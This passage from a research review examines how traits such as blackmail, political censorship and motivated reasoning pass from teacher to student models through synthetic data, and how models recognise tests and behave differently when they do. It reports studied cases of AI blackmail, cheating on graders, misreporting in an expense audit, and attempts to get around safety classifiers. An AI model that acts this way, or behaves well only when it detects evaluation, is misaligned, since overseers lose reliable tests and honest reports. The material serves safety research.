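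A model with two weights shows how this can happen. The weight $s$ affects behaviour on every prompt and $r$ affects only role-play, so the behaviour is $s$ on ordinary prompts and $s + r$ in role-play. A behaviour value of 1 means acting like Gemini and 0 means acting like Olmo. Both weights start at 0, and training continues until the model fits its data.

| Answers to ordinary prompts | Answers to role-play prompts | $s$ | $r$ | Behaviour in role-play |
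|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini's | deleted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Olmo's | deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting the role-play prompts leaves $r$ with no training signal, so the model handles such prompts using what it learned from the rest of the data. Training on Olmo's answers to those prompts does give $r$ a target, and $r$ has to move to −1 to match it because the answers conflict with the model's general tendency. A filter can only delete examples, so it produces the outcome in the second row of the table.

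The real results are more mixed. For date confusion, no other group of prompts mattered more than its size would suggest, but nearly every group tested affected the blackmail rate. Using Gemini's answers to 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, was enough to raise it. Those prompts all came from a safety dataset, and at least one of the two models had refused each of them.

The team thinks Gemini blackmails in this test because it tends to play along with a role, and that its answers pass on this tendency. If so, a filter for blackmail would target the wrong behavior. Methods that estimate the effect of removing a few training examples also fail to identify the source of a trait when any large enough part of the data can produce it, because removing a few examples then changes nothing.

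### An open replication

Gemini's SFT pipeline is private, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments exactly. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) describes a replication by Conmy, *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, that used models anyone can download. Conmy had a teacher answer 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo data, then used LoRA to train a student from a different model family on the answers. Blackmail, negative emotion and political censorship passed from teacher to student.

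The blackmail teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of the office scenario. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120B Nvidia model that had already been post-trained and rarely blackmailed.

| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| none | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all 20,000 prompts | 25.8% |
| the same, with 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| the same, with the 844 answers rewritten by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

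To rewrite an answer, Qwen responded to the prompt afresh, without seeing Gemma's text. Rewriting 4.2% of the answers removed about four fifths of the rise, while deleting the same prompts removed none of it. The last row also rules out the simpler explanation that the rise came from fine-tuning itself, which can erode a model's safety training even when the data is harmless (*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, 2026). The student trained on the rewritten answers went through nearly the same fine-tuning and ended up close to where it had started.

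For censorship, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which denied about 44% of documented facts when asked about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The student was a 3B-parameter Llama model that had only been pretrained, and it denied about 1% before training on the teacher's answers. A classifier flagged 4 of the 20,000 training answers as China-sensitive. After training without those 4, the student still denied about 35% of the facts.

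Conmy then wrote 660 prompts about China. Adding them with Qwen's answers raised the rate of false denials to 48%, while adding them with answers from a more honest model, Gemma 3 27B, lowered it to about 5%. Supplying good answers on the subject was again the fix. It isn't clear which of the original answers had passed on the denials, though early follow-up work suggests they were answers about general politics that the filter for China didn't cover.

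Negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 27B to a base Qwen model in a much milder form. After a filter removed 1,011 answers with any trace of it, the student trained on the rest still averaged 0.68 on the 10-point scale. Combining several passes of the filter removed 1,988 answers but lowered the average only to 0.63. Both students scored well above one trained on a Llama model's answers, and longer replies didn't account for the difference. This partly conflicts with Google's finding that the teacher's identity made little difference to negative emotion on the same kind of prompts. The two studies used different students, and Conmy's scores were low enough that Google's team might have missed a gap of that size.

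### Transfers that failed

Several attempts found no clear evidence of inherited habits. When Conmy trained the base version of Qwen3.5-9B on Gemma's answers, it blackmailed in at most 1% of runs. The 3B Llama did so in 1 run out of 30, but about half its responses turned into gibberish, so it was probably too weak for the result to be informative. Conmy also looked for date confusion in possible teachers and found none in 704 responses. Gemini 3 Flash, which should have shown it, didn't either, which suggests that this version of the test was too weak to detect it.

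The clearest case of a model not inheriting its teacher's habits comes from CTGT, a company that sells AI systems to financial firms. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They asked the models about 76 politically sensitive Chinese subjects and a matching subject from elsewhere for each, pairing the Great Leap Forward famine with the Holodomor, for example. Four models from other developers scored the answers for censorship from 0 to 100. DeepSeek scored 45 points higher on the Chinese subjects than on their counterparts. The gap for GPT-OSS was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 after.

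This looks like the opposite of Conmy's censorship result, but the setups differ in two ways that probably matter. GPT-OSS had already learned how to answer political questions, while Conmy's Llama student had no post-training and learned its whole manner of answering from Qwen. The CTGT data also covered only finance, while the Olmo prompts cover a wide range of topics. Prior post-training doesn't always protect a student, since Nemotron had it and still became more likely to blackmail.

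Conditional habits also seem harder to pass on through text. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to take destructive actions mainly when a trigger phrase was present. Its students inherited none of this behavior, although the teacher itself had learned the condition unevenly. By contrast, the students that answered in French only for women's names had learned from probabilities instead of text.

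In the same study, an extra filter removed one example out of 1,200, and in one training run the measured transfer jumped from 8.8% to 27.8%. Removing one example can't plausibly account for that much, so most of the jump must be chance variation between runs. Differences of a few points in this field are therefore weak evidence unless they recur across several runs. The blackmail rate in Conmy's experiment stayed between 21% and 31% across three runs.

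### A habit of reasoning

A student model can also learn motivated reasoning from its teacher, which means starting from a preferred conclusion and building a plausible case for it, such as explaining why a rule doesn't apply this time. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) used a version of Qwen3.5-9B that other researchers had trained to favour gambles over guaranteed outcomes. That model sometimes gave justifications for gambling when a rule forbade it.

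This model and the original Qwen each wrote reasoning and answers for three datasets:

- dilemmas in which either option was allowed
- dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule

Fine-tuning a fresh Qwen model on each dataset produced six students, three of which were controls that learned from the original model. The gambling model's students learned to rationalise breaking the rule. This habit also passed to a Gemma model and to a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained, so the teacher and student don't need to share starting weights for the habit to transfer.

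The habit could pass to the student even through dilemmas in which both options were allowed. No answer to these dilemmas breaks a rule, so a filter for violations would remove nothing. The student may have copied the teacher's style of argument, or it may have learned only to favour gambles and then produced excuses when a rule forbade them. Both would produce the same test results, but the second is a more ordinary kind of learning and would probably affect only choices about gambles.

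The result matters for developers who avoid risky reinforcement learning by training their model on the answers of another that has been through it. Their model may inherit the teacher's rationalising along with its abilities.

### Weighing the explanations

Google DeepMind's team listed seven hypotheses for why filtering fails. One is that pretraining fixes the trait and no SFT data can change it. This can't be right for date confusion or blackmail, because swapping the answers changed both. Most of the other hypotheses are versions of four ideas.

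**Mild examples escape the filter.** One possible explanation is that answers too subtle to flag still push the student towards the trait. Conmy's stricter filter for negative emotion tests this, since 93% of the extra answers it caught never scored above 2 out of 10. Removing these extra answers barely helped, so either even milder examples were enough, or the relevant answers don't look emotional at all. The blackmail results suggest the second, because changing the role-play answers changed the blackmail rate even though role-play isn't a weak form of blackmail. The explanation can still hold if "mild examples" includes related behaviour, but then nobody can write the filter without first knowing which behaviours are related to the trait.

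**The student infers a whole character.** *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a student trained on thousands of Gemini's answers would infer a Gemini-like Assistant, including the traits that the filter had removed from the data. This explanation fits both the smooth rise in date confusion as Gemini's share of the data grew and the failure of deletion.

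But the three Gemini traits responded differently to the same changes, which is evidence against a single "Gemini" setting that controls all of them. Conmy tested another simple version, in which the student concludes that it *is* Gemma and acts on what it read about Gemma in pretraining. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from identifying as Gemma but did not change its negative emotion. None of these experiments rules out that the student infers a character without attaching a name to it.

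**The prompts leave the behaviour open.** If no training prompt resembles the test, the data doesn't determine what the model should do there, and it falls back on pretraining or on its nearest relevant habit. The two-weight model explains deletion this way. This also explains why 660 prompts about China could override the effect of 20,000 others, and perhaps why a model with earlier post-training resisted censorship. Of the four explanations, this one has the best support as an account of when inheritance happens, but it doesn't explain where the fallback behaviour comes from, so it must be combined with one of the others.

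**The text may carry a hidden signal.** The theorem behind subliminal learning can't explain most of these results, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting weights and Conmy's students came from different model families. The text could still carry a signal that any model can pick up. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* describes earlier work in which a teacher's attitudes passed to students from other model families through an ordinary instruction dataset, even after the researchers had paraphrased all of it. Conmy is sceptical of that result because the filters may have missed revealing associations, such as mentions of rain in data from a teacher with feelings about London.

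The best evidence for such a signal comes from *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026). They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people in order to reach a goal, and another to avoid it. Both versions then answered the same science and maths questions, about 16,000 before filtering. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version could solve, and none of this data concerned safety. They trained smaller models from other model families on each version's filtered answers, then asked them to choose between a business objective and people's safety.

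IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 52% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 28% after learning from the harm-accepting one. To find what caused the difference, Tang and Yen left the divergence tokens, about 2% of all tokens, out of the loss.

| Tokens left out | Gap for Qwen2.5-7B | Gap for Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| a random selection of equal size | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
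| divergence tokens, where the teachers differ | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

A few tokens therefore accounted for a large share of the effect. They were mostly unremarkable words such as "how" and "rather", which a person reading the answers would have no reason to remove. Much of the gap remained, however, so the rest of the text must also contribute. The effect was weaker with teachers built on a Mistral model, and it almost disappeared for Granite.

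Paraphrasing didn't remove the difference either, and the result also depended on which model did the paraphrasing. When a Ministral model reworded the unmodified Qwen3-32B's answers, the Qwen2.5-7B student trained on them avoided harm 14.5 points less often than before training. When Granite reworded them, the student avoided harm 18.6 points more often than before training. A developer who cleans a dataset with a second model may be replacing one teacher's habits with another's.

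These teachers were artificial, so the size of the effect is little guide to what happens with released models. But the study shows that training on a teacher's correct answers to neutral questions can shift a student's decision on an unrelated matter, even when the two models started from different weights. A hidden signal is therefore a real possibility in ordinary pipelines, although the role-play and China results can be explained without one.

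Later training doesn't reliably remove what a student inherits. Tang and Yen gave their students a round of DPO on safety data, which made all of them more careful. The gap between students of the unmodified teacher and students of the harm-accepting one shrank from 17 points to 7 for Granite, but only from 15 to 13 for Qwen. Soligo and colleagues had far more success with Gemma's distress. DPO on 280 pairs of calm and distressed replies cut its strongly distressed responses from 35% to 0.3%.

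### What this implies about human authors

All of these studies compare one teacher model with another, or with the untrained student, and none includes human-written answers. They show that who writes the answers matters when the prompts stay the same, so replacing human authors with a model should also change which habits a student acquires. The size of that change is unknown, as is whether human answers spread habits across subjects as readily as a model's do.

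Human contractors might spread their habits less than a teacher model does, because their different tendencies would partly cancel. A single teacher writes all 20,000 answers with the same tendencies, so the answers reinforce each other, and many remain even if some are deleted. But contractors who follow the same guidelines share habits too. In Constitutional AI, for example, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies. Adding human answers as a fifth set in Google's experiment would be a natural way to test this.

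The evidence is also almost entirely behavioural. Two student models could blackmail at the same rate for different reasons: one might treat the office emails as a story and play its part, while the other might pursue its assigned goal by any means available. The answer swaps favour the role-play explanation for Gemini, but nobody removed a role-play feature from the trained model to see whether the blackmail stopped.

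Tang and Yen's control scenarios suggest a similar ambiguity. In these scenarios, reaching the goal would damage only property, so a model that avoids only harm to people should go ahead. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher held back more often than they had before training. They may have learned to avoid anything described as damage, a rule that gives the right answer only when the damage threatens people.

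## What do domain adaptation theory and sim-to-real research predict?

Domain adaptation theory studies how badly a learned rule, such as "avoid anything described as damage", can fail on a new kind of data. A model learns the rule from one kind of data, the source domain, and then applies it to another, the target domain. Here the source is synthetic alignment data, and the target is the situations people bring to a model. Roboticists face the same problem because many robots learn in a simulator before they work in the real world.

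### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to refuse a request. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of rules that a model could learn. For every rule $h$ in that set,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

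- The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of source cases that the rule gets wrong. The target error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the same share for target cases.
- The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T)$ compares how often rules disagree in the two domains. Take any two rules in $\mathcal{H}$ and find the difference between their rate of disagreement on source cases and on target cases. Half the divergence is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules.
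- The best joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves.

Suppose a model can learn only two rules for refusing requests. With shortcut A, it refuses requests that contain alarming words, and with rule B, it refuses requests that it judges would cause harm. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Synthetic cases | Human cases |
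|---|---|---|
| A is wrong | 2% | 20% |
| B is wrong | 3% | 3% |
| A and B disagree | 5% | 17% |

Training on synthetic data alone selects rule A, because its error on that data is 2%, compared with 3% for rule B. Half the divergence is 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12. Rule B has the lowest joint error, 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06, compared with 0.22 for A. The bound on A's error for human cases is therefore 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.20, which equals A's true error.

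The same numbers illustrate the proof. A and B can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2% + 3% = 5% of synthetic cases. Moving to human cases can raise that rate by at most half the divergence, or 12 percentage points, so they disagree on at most 17% of human cases. A can be wrong on a human case only if B is also wrong or the two disagree, so A's error rate on human cases is at most 3% + 17% = 20%.

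Ben-David and colleagues showed that a developer can estimate the divergence without knowing the right answers for either kind of case, by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. In the example, the best available classifier guesses "human" whenever A and B disagree. It guesses "human" for 17% of the human cases and 5% of the synthetic ones, which is the same 12-point difference.

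### What the bound leaves out

The same sum for rule B gives 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.21, so the bound ranks B slightly below the shortcut, although B is wrong on only 3% of human cases. This order doesn't depend on the invented figures. The last two terms are identical for every rule in $\mathcal{H}$, so the bound ranks rules by their source error, as training already did. It limits a model's error but doesn't predict which strategy the model learns.

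For a large language model, even the limit on the error is too loose to be useful. Human and model-written answers differ so much in length, vocabulary and perplexity that a flexible classifier should separate them easily. If two of the rules the model could learn disagree on 95% of human cases but only 5% of synthetic ones, half the divergence is at least 0.90, and the bound permits almost any error.

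Estimating the divergence from a sample adds a further term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

where $m'$ is the number of unlabelled cases from each domain, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible combination. With $d = 10$, 100,000 cases from each domain and $\delta = 0.05$, the term is already 0.20. Large networks have a far higher VC dimension. A bound this loose is no evidence that a model will fail, since it only describes the worst case.

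The best joint error, $\lambda$, matters when the two sources of labels conflict. If human and AI labellers give opposite verdicts on 10% of the same cases, no rule can agree with both, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.10. More synthetic data won't bring a model closer to the human labels on those cases.

Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a mixture, where target errors get weight $\alpha$ and source errors get weight $1-\alpha$. In the example, A's weighted error is $0.02 + 0.18\alpha$, while B's is always 0.03. Training that minimises this error selects B once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/18, or about 5.6%. A small share of human data can therefore change which rule a model learns, provided it includes cases where the rules give different answers. Similarly, in Conmy's blackmail experiment, rewriting 4.2% of the answers removed most of the inherited blackmail, although another model did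 the rewriting.

But a flexible model could learn a third rule, which uses A on cases that look synthetic and B on cases that look human. That rule is wrong on 2% of synthetic cases and 3% of human ones, so it beats both A and B on any mixture of the two. Adding human data can therefore reward a model for recognising the source. With synthetic data alone, "behave well" and "behave well when the situation looks artificial" fit equally well, so the data doesn't favour the first.

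### Training robots in simulators

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a very large number of attempts, which take time and can damage the machine. A simulator can run these attempts quickly and without damage, but its friction, motor delays and camera images never quite match the real ones. The policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements, can learn to depend on these inaccuracies and then fail on the real machine. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap.

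Adding noise to the simulator helps controllers transfer to a real robot, but only in the right amount. In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulation. The controllers transferred best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real robot's.

Domain randomisation varies everything in the simulation that the developers are unsure about, such as colours, lighting, weight and friction. A policy that relies on one value then fails in most of the simulated worlds. The real world should look like one more variation. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues used this method to train a network to find objects, with only simulated images that had random textures. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

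In the refusal example, randomisation raises the shortcut's error on the source data. If more varied synthetic requests raised A's error to 6% and left B's at 3%, training would favour B without human data.

The best-known success, a robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation in 2019 to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, also shows the method's limits. OpenAI widened the ranges of the randomised parameters as the policy improved. The real hand solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 rotations, but only 20% of the hardest ones. Randomising a simulator's parameters can't add a physical effect that the simulator leaves out, such as the way a soft fingertip deforms. Very wide ranges also make the task harder and can produce cautious movements that work only tolerably in every simulated environment.

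The hand's network also had a memory, and OpenAI could read facts about the current simulation from that memory, such as whether the cube was larger than average. The policy was detecting properties of the simulation and adjusting its movements to them. So randomisation doesn't prevent a policy from identifying its environment, and may even reward it for doing so.

### How far the analogy goes

Synthetic text has accidental regularities, just as simulators do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found several in 2026 while training Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic conversations that demonstrated good traits. To teach the model when to ask for clarification, the team wrote examples in which a user's question was too vague. The trained model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they made asking for clarification seem right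 in every conversation.

The team then had a language model search batches of the data for recurring patterns and count them. One frequent pattern was an opening sentence that directly agreed or disagreed with the user. Removing examples with this opening lowered its rate in the trained model's answers from 52% to 41%. Removing examples that opened by validating the user's emotions lowered the rate of that opening from 26% to 20%. Neither removal clearly changed the model's score on a test of whether it confirms delusions, so that score wouldn't have revealed either pattern.

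Varying irrelevant details seems to help language models too. In the closest match to random textures, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) took reinforcement learning tasks in which users make harmful requests. They kept the requests the same but added definitions of irrelevant tools and longer, more varied system prompts. Mixing in these versions produced a small but significant improvement in how fast the model learned to behave well in quite different tests, where it acted as an agent.

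Language models also differ from robots in two important ways. A simulator has a list of settings to randomise, but nobody has such a list for conversations. And while a robot should grip a cup the same way in simulation and in reality, a language model sometimes has good reason to treat the two differently, since writing a villain's blackmail letter for a novel is harmless but sending one to a real person is not.

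Most importantly, a robotics team can measure the target error by running the real robot, but AI developers can't arrange real opportunities for blackmail. They test models in invented scenarios instead, which models often write. A model that behaves well only in artificial situations would pass these tests.

### Can models tell that a situation is artificial?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it inside six open models with 7B to 49B parameters. They reused 16 pairs of short prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each layer, they averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the paired prompts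 to get a direction. They then checked whether these directions could separate real conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty.

At the best layer of every model, the direction ranked a real conversation as more "real" than a MASK test question over 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. At several layers, however, the result was below chance. Real chats and MASK questions also differ in subject and format, so the direction may partly detect those differences instead of artificiality. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had earlier used linear probes to separate tests from ordinary use, and suggested that models may easily recognise current deception tests as artificial.

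Olmo 3's training stages are more relevant to alignment data. Its base model already separated the two kinds of prompt, so the signal doesn't require synthetic alignment data. During SFT the separation improved and the direction changed, but the direction then stayed almost the same through DPO and reasoning training. Synthetic answers might have strengthened the signal, since other models wrote the answers in Olmo's SFT data, but learning the chat format might have done so too. Heidari and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because they had no version trained on human answers.

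Stronger models can recognise much subtler signs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from a pre-release test in which the UK AI Security Institute showed models a piece of real deployment data and a synthetic reproduction of it, and asked which was which. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, Opus 4.8 86% and Opus 4.7 72%. A difference in subject can't easily explain these results, because one item was a copy of the other. However, in the institute's main test without a leading prompt, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test only 9.8% of the time.

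A model's answers are a poor guide to what it recognises. In the six open models, the evaluation direction hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer. For most of the models, it did no better than random directions. Adding the direction to the activity of four models made them mention tests more often, so it has a causal effect on what they write. Heidari and colleagues didn't test whether adding it also changed how well the models behaved.

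### Do they behave differently when they can tell?

If a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, suppressing that recognition should make it behave worse. Anthropic has tried this on several models. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing the internal directions for test awareness and related concepts made the model more cooperative with harmful requests and harmful system prompts, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with the directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without any intervention. When Anthropic later ran the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, the effect on deception was slightly larger but still modest.

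These experiments come closest to testing the strategy itself, and they suggest that test awareness accounts for a limited part of the good behaviour. But that estimate could be too high or too low. A direction for "this is a test" may overlap with one for "this person is trying to trick me", so the intervention could increase cooperation with harmful requests just by making the model less suspicious, which would overstate the effect of test awareness. The intervention may also leave other internal signs of a test in place, which would understate it.

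The same change to a prompt can affect a newer model much more than its predecessor. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models in an environment with an obvious way to cheat, with or without an opening sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the sentence reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

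Fable 5.2 had also cheated in only about 10% of runs on peralice's wider set of such environments, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. A model that had learned to avoid cheating in environments that look like traps would behave roughly this way. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the large drop comes from a single environment. The added sentence could also work as a hint to behave well, whatever the model thinks about the situation.

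*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that internal readouts linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. It notes that Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. In June 2026, Anthropic had described the behavioural effects of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as modest so far.

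The readouts can come from a natural language autoencoder, a tool introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of the model turns an internal activation into a short description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, but this doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true.

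In one example from the Opus 5 card, the model was auditing expenses and noticed it was about to count a receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to mention the overlap, while the readouts contained phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient". The final report counted the receipt twice without a note. Nothing in the prompt mentioned a grader, so this looks like a habit from training that persisted where it no longer fits. But nobody intervened on the activity behind the readouts to check whether it caused the omission, and the example came from transcripts that monitors had already flagged.

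All of these models learned from mixtures of data, and none of the studies compares a model trained on synthetic alignment data with one trained on human data. The studies show that models can recognise artificial situations and sometimes act on that recognition, but they don't show that synthetic data makes either more likely.

### Training that passes one test and fails another

Kutasov and colleagues accidentally produced something close to shortcut A. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in invented scenarios, so they took the obvious approach and trained it on tens of thousands of similar scenarios, all written by Claude.

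| Synthetic training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| similar scenarios, answers that avoid the bad action | 30 million | 15% |
| similar scenarios, answers that also reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| the same, with more scenarios | 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The advice data looked much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on it matched the best result with 1/28 of the data and gave the best overall score on the audits.

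The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. It had trained on scenarios resembling the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such scenarios. Other differences between the two models could have contributed.

This doesn't require test awareness, since a model that learned a narrow rule about one type of story would give the same results. It also can't be a general effect of synthetic data, because models wrote both the narrow set and the advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last production step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

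Artificial test scenarios can also make a model behave worse. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude sometimes read the scenarios as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In such cases, poor test results might exaggerate the danger in real use.

### Teaching the reasons with synthetic documents

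When good examples fit several rules, one solution is to tell the model which rule they illustrate. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) did this by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, the developer's description of how it should behave and why.

An experiment on cheese preferences demonstrated the effect. Two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model each trained on documents about a different spec. One spec attributed a preference for certain cheeses to valuing affordability, and the other attributed it to a liking for American culture. Both copies then trained on identical conversations that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first copy favored cheaper options in subjects such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions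 on politics.

The example answers were identical, so the documents must have determined how each model generalised. This is direct evidence that developers can use synthetic data to influence which rule a model learns when several fit the examples. Li and colleagues measured preferences but didn't examine the models' internal features.

The method also worked on a more serious problem, tested with a company email agent that discovers it may be replaced. The documents and fine-tuning together cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on similar conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. The improvement carried over to long tasks with tools even though the fine-tuning data consisted of single exchanges with a user. With enough reasoning data, though, fine-tuning alone did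 nearly as well as the combination on Qwen3-32B.

Explaining the rules in the spec also helped. When the spec contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons behind the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same length as those reasons reduced it to 12%.

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 3 Flash followed a similar plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote documents describing a Gemini with good traits, and conversations in which an assistant displayed those traits. The conversations were single exchanges about difficult advice, while the four safety tests involved elements such as tools, threats to the model's autonomy, or a user whose delusions grew over many turns. Training on the conversations improved all four results, some only mildly, and training on the documents improved most of them.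 General ability stayed about the same.

The documents were harder to use than the conversations, and for weeks they damaged the model's other abilities. After training on early versions, the model could list the right values when asked but did not reliably act on them. A model can therefore learn a description of good behaviour as a fact without adopting it as a strategy.

### When the effect fades

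OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) is the main evidence against expecting synthetic documents to work by themselves. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that choose a good action, and a second copy on the same number about AIs that choose a bad one. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

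On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. On most conversation tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples scored about the same, and on one broad test the copy trained on bad examples did better. Averaged over tests in which the model acted as an agent, the three were indistinguishable. The effect faded as the tests became less like the training data, which is roughly what one would fear from domain adaptation theory.

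Differences in training may explain part of the conflict between this result and the successful studies. OpenAI gave its models no examples of good behaviour after the documents, and Li and colleagues found that documents and examples together had a much larger effect than either alone. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's covered subjects such as maths and programming. OpenAI's documents also differed in telling stories about AI systems in general instead of explaining one model's own principles.

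Even the successful studies mostly measured behaviour in invented scenarios. OpenAI warns that training on documents about AI safety could make models better at recognising tests, which would improve their scores without making them safer elsewhere. DeepMind's team checked the realism of its audits to reduce this risk, but a model that can tell a real conversation from a close copy 95% of the time may still recognise them as tests.

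Data from real use avoids the problem, though there is much less of it. In one test, OpenAI regenerated the last reply in real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tended to produce deception. The models trained on good examples and those trained on bad examples again scored about the same. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 during internal use and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access services illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That rate is encouraging, but it can't be compared directly with rates from scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, because most real tasks give a model no reason to misbehave.

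## Does training on model output narrow what a model learns?

A model trained on another model's output is most likely to miss rare cases, and opportunities for serious misbehaviour are rare in real use. If models train on model output for many generations, the rare cases disappear first, followed by most of the remaining variety. This is called model collapse. Much of the worry about synthetic data comes from research on this effect, but most of that research is about pretraining data and long chains of models, whereas developers usually generate alignment data once or a few times.

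### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one answer in 1,000 deals with some unusual situation. A random sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no such answer ($0.999^{1000}$). A model that exactly fits a sample with no such answer gives that kind of answer zero probability, so it can't appear in any later sample. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that if this process continues with samples of a fixed size, only one answer is left in the end. Each answer's chance of being the one left equals its original share, so a common answer is more likely to remain than a rare one.

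The normal (Gaussian) distribution shows how fast variety shrinks. Fit one to $n$ samples, draw $n$ new samples from the fit, fit again, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean sits closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly too small on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2_{t+1} \mid \hat\sigma^2_t] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\hat\sigma^2_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2_t] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^t\sigma^2_0$$

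In the table, $n = 100$. The last column shows how often a normal distribution with that row's variance and the original mean produces a case more than three original standard deviations from that mean.

| Generation | Expected variance | Cases beyond three standard deviations |
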